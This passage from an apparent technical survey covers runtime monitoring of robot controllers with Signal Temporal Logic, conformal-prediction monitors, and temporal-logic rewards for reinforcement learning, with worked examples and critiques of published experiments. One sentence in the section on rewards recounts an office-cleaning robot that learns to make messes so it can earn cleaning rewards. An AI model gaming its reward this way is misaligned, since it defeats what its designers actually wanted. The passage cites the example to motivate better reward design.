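The robustness of an unfinished run depends on samples that do not exist yet. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore compute the lowest and highest robustness the finished run could still have. The recursion is the same as before but works on intervals. At times the monitor has observed, both ends of a predicate's interval equal its margin, while at future times the interval covers every value the margin could take. "Not" swaps the two ends and changes their signs. Minima and maxima apply to the lower ends and the upper ends separately.

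The five-step robot from earlier must stay more than 0.5 metres from obstacles and at some step come within 0.2 metres of its goal. If the monitor has received steps 0 to 2 and can assume only that distances are never negative, then at steps 3 and 4 the obstacle margin could be anything from −0.5 upwards, and the goal margin anything up to 0.2. The smallest obstacle margin so far is 0.3, so the final value of the "always" part will be between −0.5 and 0.3. The largest goal margin so far is −0.8, so the final value of the "eventually" part will be between −0.8 and 0.2. "And" takes the minimum at each end, which gives [−0.8, 0.2] for the whole formula.

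| After step | "Always" part | "Eventually" part | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−0.5, 1.5] | [−2.8, 0.2] | [−2.8, 0.2] |
| 1 | [−0.5, 0.7] | [−1.8, 0.2] | [−1.8, 0.2] |
| 2 | [−0.5, 0.3] | [−0.8, 0.2] | [−0.8, 0.2] |
| 3 | [−0.5, 0.3] | [−0.2, 0.2] | [−0.5, 0.2] |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the lower end is positive, the run will satisfy the formula whatever happens next, and if the upper end is negative, the run will violate it. Otherwise the verdict is open, as it is here until the last sample. If the obstacle distance at step 2 had been 0.4 instead of 0.8, the value of the "always" part could not have ended above −0.1. The interval would have been [−0.8, −0.1], and the monitor could have reported a violation two steps before the end. However, no monitor of this kind can confirm before the end of a run that a rule holds throughout it.

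The recursion can return an interval wider than the true range of possible values when the same signal appears in more than one predicate, although Deshmukh and colleagues state that it gives the range exactly. Suppose $x$ is still unknown but lies between −1 and 1. The formula "$x>0$ or not $x>0$" will have robustness $|x|$, which is between 0 and 1, but the recursion treats the two parts as independent and returns [−1, 1]. The interval always contains the true range, so the extra width may delay a monitor's verdict but never makes it wrong.

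### Updating the interval, and what it costs

To avoid repeating nearly all the earlier computation at each new sample, Deshmukh and colleagues store the formula as a tree, with the predicates as leaves and the whole formula at the root. Each node has an interval of possible values for each moment at which its value matters. The algorithm finds those moments by adding up the time windows on the way down from the root. For example, the delivery robot must slow down within five seconds whenever a person is near. If this rule applies for sixty seconds, the distance matters up to second 60 and the speed up to second 65. When a new sample arrives, the algorithm replaces the interval at a leaf with a single value and carries any resulting changes up the tree.

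The nodes for "always" and "eventually" compute the minimum or maximum over a sliding window. With a five-second window and a hundred samples a second, comparing every value in every window would take about five hundred comparisons per position. Deshmukh and colleagues use Daniel Lemire's faster method, which stores only the samples that could still be the minimum. The speeds in the robot's first recorded run, for example, are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.0. With a window of three samples, the method deletes 0.8 when 0.5 arrives, because 0.5 is lower and will stay in the window longer. When 0.6 arrives, it keeps both 0.3 and 0.6, because 0.6 could become the minimum once 0.3 has left the window. The oldest stored sample is always the current minimum, so the successive minima are 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.0. The method adds and removes each sample only once, so a pass over the run takes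 about the same time however long the window is.

For a finished recording, one such pass per operator is enough, and the amount of computation grows with the size of the formula times the number of samples. Computing the interval online takes more computation because a new sample can change the interval of every moment whose window is still open, so the algorithm has to pass over those moments again. Time per sample and memory both grow with the number of subformulas and the number of samples in the horizon. At a hundred samples a second, the monitor may need 6,500 intervals for the speed predicate in the slowing-down rule alone.

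Operators without a time limit would seem to need endless lists. For several common patterns, however, Deshmukh and colleagues found that one or two stored numbers are enough to score the run as if it ended at the latest sample. For "always", the monitor stores the lowest margin so far. For "every request eventually gets a response", it stores one number $T$ and updates it by

$$T_{new}=\max\big(q,\;\min(p,\,T_{old})\big),$$

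where $p$ is the new sample's score for "no request" and $q$ its score for "response". For $GF\varphi$, which requires $\varphi$ to keep recurring forever, the score is just $\varphi$'s score at the latest sample. It contains no information about whether $\varphi$ has recurred before or will again.

Online monitoring saves time when it can stop enough runs early. Deshmukh and colleagues tried it on a diesel-engine model that takes five seconds to simulate one second of operation. With one setting of an overshoot rule, the monitor stopped 801 of 1,000 simulations early and cut the total time from 33.4 hours to 26.2. With a setting that always required the whole run, monitoring added less than 0.2% to the time. They also monitored students' robot controllers in an automatic grading system. The saving reached 24% on one of the nine tests, and on seven of them monitoring took less than 1% of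 the simulation time. In the worst case, the monitor ran for about 25 minutes to save 6 minutes of simulation.

*RTAMT* uses the simpler method of delaying its online monitors' output. It rewrites each time-bounded formula as a formula about the past. "If a person is within a metre, the robot will slow to 0.3 m/s within five seconds" becomes "if a person was within a metre five seconds ago, the robot has slowed to 0.3 m/s at some point since". The robustness is the same and exact, but it arrives five seconds later. If the robot slows after one second, the confirmation comes four seconds later than it could have. A newer tool, *mstlo* (2026), lets the designer choose among delayed values, robustness intervals and early true-or-false verdicts.

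On a desktop computer, RTAMT's slowest configuration, which runs in Python, took about half a millisecond per sample, fast enough for about 2,000 samples a second. The C++ version of the online monitors was roughly ten times faster in tests with windows of up to a million time units. Monitoring speed is therefore unlikely to limit a robot with a handful of rules.

RTAMT's developers also used it to locate faults in a simulated Toyota service robot. One formula required the robot to stay more than 0.3 metres from obstacles, and three others covered its perception, path planner and controller. When they deliberately broke the planner, the robot hit a desk. The robustness of the planner formula turned negative before that of the collision formula, while the perception and controller formulas kept positive robustness, which pointed to the planner as the cause. The simulator gave the monitor the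 true positions of the robot and the obstacles. A real robot would have to estimate these positions with its sensors, and a monitor that receives the same wrong distance as the policy will report no violation.

### Formulas that no finite run can settle

Andreas Bauer and colleagues developed monitors for LTL that output "satisfied" if every infinite continuation of the run so far satisfies the formula, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. For some formulas, the verdict stays "undecided" however long the run gets. One example is $GF\,\textit{dock}$, which requires a patrol robot to return to its dock infinitely often. After any finite run, the robot might still do so, or it might never return again. The verdict also stays "undecided" for "every request eventually gets a response" if the response has no deadline.

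In *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, Mascle, Neider and colleagues call the beginning of a run "ugly" if no further observation can lead to a verdict. A formula is *monitorable* if it has no ugly beginnings. Bauer and colleagues tested their monitors on 97 formulas based on a survey of common software requirements, and 43 (44%) of these formulas are not monitorable. For each of the 43, the smallest correct monitor has a single state and always outputs "undecided".

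Mascle and colleagues apply a version of LTL with five truth values, called *robust LTL*. Despite the name, it does not measure margins as STL robustness does. Its truth values are degrees of violation over time. For a drone that should always fly stably, the five possibilities are that it is stable always, always from some point on, infinitely often but with endless interruptions, only finitely often, or never. A monitor can track these by keeping four questions open:

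- Is the drone always stable?
- Is it always stable from some point on?
- Is it stable infinitely often?
- Is it stable at least once?

After a shaky take-off, the answer to "always" is no and the other answers remain undecided. Once the drone stabilizes, the answer to "at least once" becomes yes. An ordinary LTL monitor would report a violation at take-off and nothing after that.

All 97 formulas are monitorable in this sense, and in 76 cases the new monitor has more distinct outputs than the old one. But the requirement is much weaker, because the monitor only has to be always still able to settle at least one of the four questions. For the patrol robot, it can only determine whether the robot has been at the dock at least once. No monitor can determine from an unfinished run whether the robot will keep returning. Some formulas, including the negation of the patrol formula, remain unmonitorable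 even under the five-valued semantics.

In practice, the extra outputs make the monitors only slightly larger. The new monitors had at most eight states, compared with six for the old ones. In the worst case, the size of either kind grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but each monitor is built only once, before the robot runs.

### Predicting the rest of the run

The robustness interval allows for any continuation, including impossible ones. If the five-step robot were three metres from its goal with one step left, the upper end of the interval could still be 0.2, although the robot covers only about a metre per step. A *predictive monitor* instead uses a forecast of the remaining trajectory, often from a neural network trained on earlier runs. It computes the robustness of the observed part and the forecast together, but it is hard to decide how far to trust the result.

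Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, derive a safety margin from the predictor's past errors. They set aside $K$ recorded runs that the predictor has not trained on. For each run $i$ they compare the predicted robustness $\hat\rho^{(i)}$ with the actual robustness $\rho^{(i)}$ and compute the error $R^{(i)}=\hat\rho^{(i)}-\rho^{(i)}$, which is positive if the prediction was too optimistic. They then choose an acceptable failure probability $\delta$, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take as the margin

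$$C=R^{(p)},\qquad p=\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil .$$

For a new run, the actual robustness is then at least the predicted robustness minus $C$ with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$P\big(\rho\ge\hat\rho-C\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

This method is called *conformal prediction*. Suppose there are 19 calibration runs, $\delta$ is 0.1, and the three largest errors are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.31 metres. Then $p=20\times0.9=18$, and the margin is the 18th smallest error, 0.15 metres. If the predicted robustness of a new run is 0.25, the lower bound is 0.10 and the monitor gives the all-clear. If the prediction is 0.10, the bound is −0.05 and the monitor raises an alarm.

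The guarantee depends on the twenty errors, 19 old and one new, being *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability distribution doesn't depend on their order. Independent runs of the same policy in the same conditions meet this requirement. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it is among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20. The guarantee holds for any predictor, but a poor one produces a larger margin and more alarms. With too few calibration runs, $p$ exceeds $K$ and the margin is infinite. A finite margin requires at least 19 runs for $\delta=0.05$ and at least 99 for $\delta=0.01$.

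The guarantee holds on average over all runs and over the random choice of calibration runs, but not separately for the runs that get an all-clear. With $\delta=0.1$, up to 100 in 1,000 runs may fall below their bound on average. If the monitor gives only 200 all-clears in those 1,000 runs, half of them could be wrong without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only a prediction made at one fixed moment. If a monitor repeats the check ten times a second, the probability that it is wrong at least once can exceed $\delta$.

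Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16, predicting whether the aircraft would stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration runs and $\delta=0.05$. The error stayed within the margin in 96 of 100 test runs, and none of the all-clears was wrong. They also tested two lane-keeping controllers in a driving simulator, with 200 calibration runs each. For each controller, the error stayed within the margin in 95 of 100 test runs. One of the 200 test runs produced a false all-clear.

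An indirect version of the method puts a margin around each predicted state and then computes the worst robustness within those margins. Unlike the single margin on robustness, this shows which predicate is at risk and when. But it has to divide $\delta$ among all the future steps. With 200 steps and $\delta=0.05$, each step gets 0.00025, and a finite margin requires at least 3,999 calibration runs.

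### A conformal monitor on a learned policy

Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, connected such a monitor to a learned policy. The policy sets the throttle of a simulated F-16 to hold a target airspeed, normally 500 feet per second. Only airspeed and engine power vary in the simulation, and everything else stays fixed in straight, level flight. In the basic version, the specification requires the airspeed to stay within 5% of the target for the last ten seconds of a one-minute run. The training reward did not include the specification.

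The experiment tested the policy alone and with each of two additions. The first, called a rule-based STL shield, limits how fast the throttle may change but does not evaluate any formula. The second, the conformal monitor, uses a linear model to predict the airspeed six steps (0.6 seconds) ahead and adds a margin with $\delta=0.30$. If some permitted throttle setting keeps the worst-case robustness positive, the monitor applies the least restrictive such setting. Otherwise it applies the setting with the highest worst-case robustness. Each combination of controller and scenario had 20 runs.

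| Scenario | Requirement | Policy alone | With throttle limiter | With conformal monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | within 5% for 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild stress | within 4% for 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate stress | within 3% for 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong stress | within 2% for 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

The strong scenario adds a different aerodynamic model, a throttle cap, sensor noise, delays and a sudden change of target. In this scenario, the policy satisfied the specification in 19 of 20 runs with the conformal monitor and in 12 without it. The monitor's result was only four runs better than the simple throttle limiter's, which could easily be chance, and the two had the same average robustness of 0.017. The monitor also slowed the aircraft's response. After a change of target in otherwise normal conditions, the aircraft settled in 2.3 seconds with the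 policy alone, 4.7 with the limiter and 6.3 with the conformal monitor.

The experiment doesn't support Beirami and Islam's claim of a strong probabilistic guarantee under changed conditions. They calibrated the predictor on runs of the unassisted policy in normal conditions, so its errors under stress are not exchangeable with the calibration errors. Even in normal conditions, $\delta=0.30$ allows the one-step margin to fail 30% of the time, and the monitor chains six such predictions. The 95% success rate was observed in 20 runs of one simulated scenario, so it is only a rough estimate.

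### When the policy or the surroundings change

Training a policy further or moving a robot from a simulator to a real room changes the trajectories that the policy produces. The old errors may then no longer be a fair sample of the new ones, so the guarantee can lapse without any visible sign. The obvious remedy is to collect new runs and recalibrate.

If new runs are scarce, a larger margin can cover a limited change. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, assume a known upper limit $\varepsilon$ on the difference between the old and new distributions. One way to measure that difference is *total variation*, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With this measure, their formula for the margin reduces to using

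$$p=\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta+\varepsilon)\rceil .$$

In the example with 19 runs and $\delta=0.1$, a change of $\varepsilon=0.05$ moves the margin from the 18th smallest error to the 19th, which increases it from 0.15 to 0.31 metres. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ there is no finite margin. More calibration runs would not help, because the method cannot give a finite margin for a change of $\delta$ or more.

Small physical changes can use up this allowance. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a simulated robot arm picks up a box that starts somewhere in a square 20 centimetres wide. The changed version shifts the square one centimetre along each side, which makes the total variation between the two distributions of starting positions almost 0.10. The margin depends on the prediction errors, which may change less than the starting positions do. But to measure the change in the errors, Zhao and colleagues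 compared 800 runs from each setting, and someone with 800 runs from the new setting could recalibrate on them instead.

The correction works when the limit is right. In a simpler example based on an F-16's altitude, the noise was increased by about a sixth after calibration. The target coverage was 80%, with $\varepsilon=0.142$. The ordinary margin fell short of this target, while the enlarged margin reached it.

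### After the alarm

A monitor's alarm has different uses depending on when it comes. If the robustness interval has fallen entirely below zero, the run will violate the specification however it continues, but the system can still stop the simulation, record the fault or limit further harm. A predictive alarm may leave time to prevent the violation, provided the forecast extends further ahead than the time the robot needs to brake or turn away.

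Runtime assurance, a common arrangement, pairs an unverified controller, such as a learned policy, with a simpler fallback that takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. The indirect conformal method can also inform a planner, since it identifies the predicate at risk. A shield goes further and changes individual actions. All of these need a safe alternative at the time of the alarm, and the monitor does not supply one. When no throttle setting kept the worst-case robustness positive, Beirami and Islam's controller could only choose the least bad setting.

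Intervening can also invalidate the monitor's statistical guarantee. If the calibration runs come from the policy acting alone, a run in which a fallback has taken over is no longer exchangeable with them. The predictor may keep forecasting what the policy would have done. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to calibrate on runs of the whole system, with the monitor and its fallback switched on.

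## Robustness as a training reward

Besides monitoring an existing policy, robustness can serve as the reward for training one. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, proposed this as a remedy for reward hacking. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that earns a reward for each mess it cleans up, and so learns to make a mess first. In their method, the designer writes a formula and the robustness recursion turns it into the reward, so any run with a positive reward has satisfied the formula.

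### Truncated LTL

Li and colleagues did not use STL itself because, as they describe it, STL requires a time window on every temporal operator, and for many tasks the designer has no good way to choose one. A robot putting a beer in the fridge has to open the door, place the bottle and close the door, but how many seconds each step takes hardly matters. If the designer chooses a window too short for the robot's motors, no policy can satisfy the formula, even though the robot could do the task given more time.

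Their *truncated linear temporal logic* (TLTL) keeps predicates, minima and maxima but makes time windows optional. An operator without a window covers the rest of the run, however long that is. TLTL also adds an operator $T$, "then". The formula $\varphi\,T\,\psi$ holds if $\psi$ holds at some moment and $\varphi$ held at least once before it:

$$\rho(\varphi\,T\,\psi,\,t)=\max_{t'\ge t}\min\Big(\rho(\psi,t'),\;\max_{t\le t''<t'}\rho(\varphi,t'')\Big).$$

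Unlike "until", it does not require $\varphi$ to keep holding in between.

They first tested TLTL on a simulated three-jointed arm that moves in a plane. In one task, the tip of the arm had to reach a goal and stay there without entering either of two obstacles:

$$FG(d_{goal}<0.2)\;\wedge\;G(d_1>r_1\wedge d_2>r_2).$$

On a finite run, "eventually always" depends only on the last sample, because every stretch that lasts until the end includes that sample and the shortest consists of it alone. The reward is therefore either how far inside the goal region the arm finishes or its smallest clearance from an obstacle, whichever is smaller. A harder task had three obstacles and three goals, which the arm had to visit in a fixed order without returning to any of them.

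The comparison included two hand-written rewards. The discrete reward gave, for example, 5 points for being at the goal and −2 for being inside an obstacle. The continuous reward was a weighted sum of distances to goals and obstacles, with weights chosen by grid search. On the single-goal task, the continuous reward did about as well as the TLTL reward. On the ordered task, the TLTL reward did much better than both, and the arm learned nothing useful from the discrete reward. These results come from four random seeds, and policies were scored by TLTL robustness, which favours the policy trained on it. Li and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that only robustness has a fixed meaning, because the other two scores depend on arbitrary weights.

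They then trained a real Baxter robot to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula required the arm never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot eventually, to keep the gripper closed until then and to keep it open afterwards. Training took 80 updates of ten runs each, at about six seconds a run. They removed the toaster during training so that the arm could pass through the toaster's position without harm. The resulting policy succeeded in all ten trials. A policy trained on a hand-written reward failed because it never learned when to open the gripper. That reward had three weights, which were hard to tune because an exhaustive search for good values was not feasible on a physical robot. A better-tuned reward might also have worked.

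Li and colleagues count the minimum as one of their method's strengths. At any time only the worst part of the task affects the score, so training focuses on the bottleneck. Varnai and Dimarogonas later named this property shadowing and treated it as a defect. It helps only if the parts have comparable scales. For the toaster, Li and colleagues had to rescale the gripper's margin by hand, because otherwise training could have focused entirely on one part.

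### One reward at the end or one at every step

In these experiments, the robot received its reward once, at the end of the run. The five-step robot from earlier, which must stay more than 0.5 metres from obstacles and come within 0.2 metres of its goal at some step, would receive 0.1 after step 4 and nothing before. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, object that such a reward credits every action in the run equally. If one bad turn gives a 500-step run a negative score, the learner penalises the other 499 actions too, and it needs many runs to work out which action caused the failure.

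The alternative is to reward the robot at each step with the change in robustness since the previous step, computing robustness each time as if the run ended there. If $\Phi_t$ is the robustness of the run up to step $t$, the reward is $r_t=\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}$. The table shows these rewards for the five-step run and for a variant in which the robot passes only 0.1 metres from an obstacle at step 2.

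| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run: robustness so far | −2.8 | −1.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Original run: reward | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Close pass: robustness so far | −2.8 | −1.8 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Close pass: reward | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

In the original run, the rewards add up to 2.9, the total change from −2.8 to 0.1. The intermediate values cancel in every run. The starting value does not depend on the policy, so the policy that collects the most reward also has the highest final robustness. If the learner discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, the intermediate values cancel when the reward is $\gamma\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}$, and the discounted sum over $N$ steps is $\gamma^N\Phi_N-\Phi_0$. The robot now gets immediate feedback that each step towards the goal was good.

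The close pass exposes two weaknesses. At step 2 the robot violates the distance rule by 0.4 metres but still receives the full reward of 1.0, because the goal part is lower, at −0.8, and sets the total. From step 3 on, the "always" part holds the total at −0.4. No later behaviour can raise a minimum over the whole run, so the robot gets no reward for reaching the goal at step 4. It would also lose no reward by going back towards the obstacle, provided it never came closer than 0.1 metres. A learner that breaks the rule early in most of its runs, as untrained learners do, therefore gets no signal for much of its training. The reward also depends on the smallest margin so far, which is not part of the robot's current state.

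Balakrishnan and Deshmukh avoid a permanent penalty by scoring short windows of the run instead of everything since the start. The learner waits until a window is complete, then gives each state in it the robustness of what followed. They tested this on the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart. The usual reward gives one point for every step in which the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within two units of the centre. Policies trained on it tend to let the cart drift slowly to one side, since the episode ends before the cart leaves the track. The replacement formula required the pole to stay within two degrees of upright, the cart to stay within half a unit of the centre, and the cart's speed to return repeatedly to almost zero. The policy trained on this formula kept the pole up for longer, and did so much earlier in training.

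Their quadrotor experiment is harder to interpret. The formula gave the drone five seconds to reach its goal, but each window held only half a second of data (100 samples at 200 per second). The reward therefore measured how close the drone came to the goal within half a second or less, and the five-second deadline had little effect on it.

### Temporal behaviour trees

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, keep the step-by-step change in robustness and try to fix both weaknesses. Their method, TBTCL, starts from a *temporal behaviour tree*, an existing formalism for analysing recorded runs. The tree's leaves are STL formulas, and its branches combine them with four operators.

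| Operator | Requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | First A, then B | Cut the run in two at the best place and take the lower of A's score on the first piece and B's on the second |
| Parallel, with quorum $M$ | At least $M$ of the parts, over the same stretch | The $M$-th highest of the parts' scores |
| Fallback | Any one of several alternatives | The highest score of any alternative, starting from any moment |
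| Repetition | A, a given number of times | Cut the run into that many pieces at the best places and take the lowest score |

A task such as "reach S, and afterwards at least three of these five targets" needs one sequence operator and one parallel operator, whereas an LTL formula has to list the combinations of targets. The five-step robot's specification is a parallel operator with two parts and a quorum of two, so its robustness is the ordinary minimum of the two parts' robustness values.

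The reward has three terms. The main one is the change in the tree's robustness, $\alpha(\gamma_s\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1})$, with a scale $\alpha$ and a discount $\gamma_s$ of its own. A safety term adds

$$\beta\sum_{\text{safety leaves}}\min\big(0,\;\text{margin at this step}\big),$$

which costs the agent something at every step it spends in violation, in proportion to the depth of the violation. This restores a signal after an "always" has failed. Under the authors' settings, $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.5$, the robot in the close pass would gain 5 for its progress at step 2 and lose 0.2 for the violation, so the penalty is mild unless the robot lingers. A parallel term counters shadowing by rewarding changes in the sum of all the parts' scores. Its value returns to zero at the end of the run, so it adds only a constant to the total and does not change which policy is best.

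TBTCL also derives a curriculum from the tree. Each leaf becomes a training stage. A sequence sets the order of the stages, a parallel operator adds a stage in which the agent practises the parts together, and a repetition adds one stage for each further round. The same policy trains throughout, and only the reward changes. The agent spends at least 50 episodes on each stage and moves to the next once its average robustness over the last 80 episodes exceeds 0.05 or its success rate reaches 80%. After the last stage, it trains on the whole tree. If it stalls, it trains for up to 30 episodes on only the leaf that most often had the lowest score.

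Krsmanović and Finkbeiner tested six specifications, four in a grid world and two in a continuous plane where the agent controls a point's acceleration. They trained each method for two million steps on each of 20 random seeds. The table shows the average share of test episodes that satisfied the specification. "Plain STL shaping" is a dense robustness reward without a curriculum.

| Method | Grid: reach | Grid: red, then blue | Grid: three rounds of red, then blue | Grid: reach and avoid | Plane: reach | Plane: reach and avoid |
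|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBTCL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Plain STL shaping | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Büchi-automaton reward | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Automaton-based curriculum | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Separate sub-policies (SPECTRL) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| One point on completion | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

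On sequences and patrols, the gains came entirely from the dense reward, not the curriculum. The methods' results differed when the agent had to reach a target while avoiding something. In the grid, the lead of 0.85 over 0.74 is about the size of the statistical error. In the plane, the gap between 0.64 and 0 is clear, and the two researchers removed parts of the method to find the cause. Without the safety term, success was 0 even with the curriculum. With the full reward but no curriculum it was 0.37, and removing only the retraining on weak leaves gave 0.60. The safety term was therefore necessary, as expected if plain shaping failed because its signal was flat after a violation. The term had no effect in the grid because a collision ended the episode.

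The experiments hardly test the parallel term. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner switched it off for any parallel operator with a safety part, and both specifications that use a parallel operator include a safety part in it. Switching the term on raised the results from 0.85 and 0.64 to 0.89 and 0.70, differences too small to mean much.

Even the full method is sensitive to the random seed and to its settings. On the continuous reach-and-avoid task, eight of the 20 seeds succeeded in at least 90% of episodes, two never succeeded and ten fell in between. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.1 cut average success to 0.20, and doubling the number of episodes in the promotion window cut it to 0.42. The sum of the rewards reduces to the final robustness only if the discount $\gamma_s$ equals the learning algorithm's discount of 0.995, but success fell to 0 with that value. One likely reason is that $0.995^{300}$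 is about 0.22, so at the end of a 300-step run the final robustness counts for less than a quarter of its size. An agent that stands still while its robustness is negative also collects a small positive reward at every step. The main experiments used $\gamma_s=1$, so the learner maximized a slightly different sum from the one in the theory.

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge that both test domains are small, that the extra terms need tuning, and that searching for the best cuts takes a lot of computation on long runs. With the tree, the designer doesn't have to write a reward by hand but still has to choose its weights.

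### Funnels and tubes

Another approach dispenses with the robustness of the whole run and tells the agent where it should be at each moment. Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a *funnel*, an allowance that shrinks over time:

$$w(t)=(w_0-w_\infty)\,e^{-lt}+w_\infty,\qquad r_t=\rho_\psi(s_t)-\big(\rho_{max}-w(t)\big).$$

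Here $\psi$ is the part of the formula inside the temporal operator, $\rho_\psi(s_t)$ is its margin in the current state and $\rho_{max}$ is the largest margin it can have. The designer chooses the rate $l$ so that the required margin reaches zero at a set time. For "always between $a$ and $b$" that time is $a$, and for "eventually between $a$ and $b$" it can be any time in the window. The reward is positive whenever the agent is inside the funnel, and an agent that stays inside throughout satisfies the formula. The reward depends only on the current state and the time, so the agent needs to know the time but doesn't need to remember past states.

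For the five-step robot's goal, "come within 0.2 metres by step 4", the funnel amounts to a shrinking limit on the distance to the goal. Suppose the robot can never be more than three metres away and $w_\infty$ is 0.1.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance allowed | 3.00 | 1.35 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Actual distance | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Reward | 0.00 | −0.65 | −0.36 | −0.07 | 0.10 |

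The robot satisfies the formula but is penalized at three of the five steps. The funnel requires fast early progress, which the formula does not, and a robot with a low top speed might be unable to comply. Training also maximizes the sum of the rewards, so large rewards at some steps can outweigh the penalties for leaving the funnel at others. Saxena and colleagues say that the method's advantages are empirical and lack formal guarantees. The method also covers only part of STL: "always", "eventually" and "eventually always" applied to formulas without further temporal operators, and combinations of these with "and".

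It is easy to make mistakes when working out such rewards by hand. One of their tasks is to hold a pendulum at a given angle $\theta$ with its angular velocity $\omega$ close to zero, both to within 0.05. The margin they print is 0.05 minus the smaller of the two errors, but it should be 0.05 minus the larger, because both conditions must hold. The printed formula would give the highest possible score to a pendulum hanging motionless at the wrong angle. This may be only a misprint, and their code may be correct.

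Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, replace the funnel on the margin with a tube in the state space. A *spatiotemporal tube* is a region that moves and changes size over time, such that every trajectory that stays inside it satisfies the formula. For a tube with a round cross-section, with centre $c(t)$ and radius $R(t)$, the reward is

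$$r_t=k\,\big(R(t)-\lVert x_t-c(t)\rVert\big),$$

which is highest at the centre and negative outside. Nested operators and overlapping deadlines no longer complicate the reward, because whoever built the tube has already dealt with them.

The method's main assumption is that someone supplies a valid tube before training starts. The agent must also be able to measure its full state. A tube fixes one way of doing the task, such as passing an obstacle on the left, even if the right would have been easier for the policy. Validity depends only on the formula, so a valid tube may still move faster than the robot can follow. For box-shaped tubes, the reward adds up the margins in each dimension, so an agent can be outside the tube in one dimension and still receive a positive total.

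In three simulated case studies, computing the tube took between one second and one minute, and training took between 15 minutes and an hour. A wheeled robot visited two regions on schedule while avoiding obstacles. A spacecraft stayed within its actuator limits, which an existing formula-based tube controller had exceeded. A cart that had to swing a pole upright and then carry it to two places at set times briefly left its tube during the first visit, then recovered. Jagabathula and colleagues present the recovery as an advantage, since some analytical controllers fail once they leave the tube. They also concede that leaving the tube could cause a collision, and that their method gives no hard safety guarantee.

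### When a dense reward helps

Robustness helps most clearly on tasks that an untrained agent almost never completes by chance but can get gradually closer to completing. In Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's grid, the agent learned to reach one cell when its only reward was a single point for completion. With that reward it almost never learned to reach two cells in order, but with dense robustness it always did. Similarly, in the arm experiments, a tuned distance reward did about as well as robustness on one goal but not on three.

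To be useful as a training reward, robustness needs predicates that measure progress. Distance to a goal usually does, but if there is a wall in between, the agent's score has to fall while it goes around. A predicate such as "the door is open" may only take the values 1 and −1, in which case its robustness gives no more guidance than a true-or-false reward. Safety rules need separate treatment, either by adding a penalty at each step, as in TBTCL, or by ending the run at the first violation.

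The best version of robustness depends on what the designer wants beyond the formula. In *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, Singh and Saha (2025) trained simulated robots to move forward without falling, using the robustness of a recent window as the reward at each step. They compared a new operator, SSS, with the ordinary minimum and three published alternatives. SSS averages the parts and subtracts a penalty for the spread between them. It is smooth and free of shadowing but not sound. With their settings, a part violated by 0.1 and another satisfied by 2 combine to a positive score of about 0.29. They argue that a reward does not need the correct sign, because training depends on which behaviour scores higher.

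Their table supports a narrower conclusion than their claim that SSS is the most suitable reward. The margins below come from ordinary robustness, averaged over time and 100 test runs.

| Robot | Distance, minimum | Distance, SSS | Margin, minimum | Margin, SSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 308 | 542 | 7.30 | 12.04 |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 17.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 85.0 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
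| Walker | 8.6 | 18.7 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 7.2 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 26.8 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

SSS produced faster robots in every case. But the formulas set only a low minimum speed, 0.5 metres per second for the hopper, and on the five robots with safety rules the plain minimum achieved about the same margin or a better one. Safety margins have a ceiling, set for example by the robot's standing height. Once the speed margin is above that ceiling, the minimum stops rewarding extra speed, while an average continues to reward it. The minimum therefore worked well for satisfying these formulas, which did not require a fast robot. The swimmer's formula did not even require net forward progress. Trained on the minimum, the swimmer had a healthy positive margin but ended up behind its starting point, presumably because brief forward surges were enough to satisfy "eventually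 faster than 0.1".

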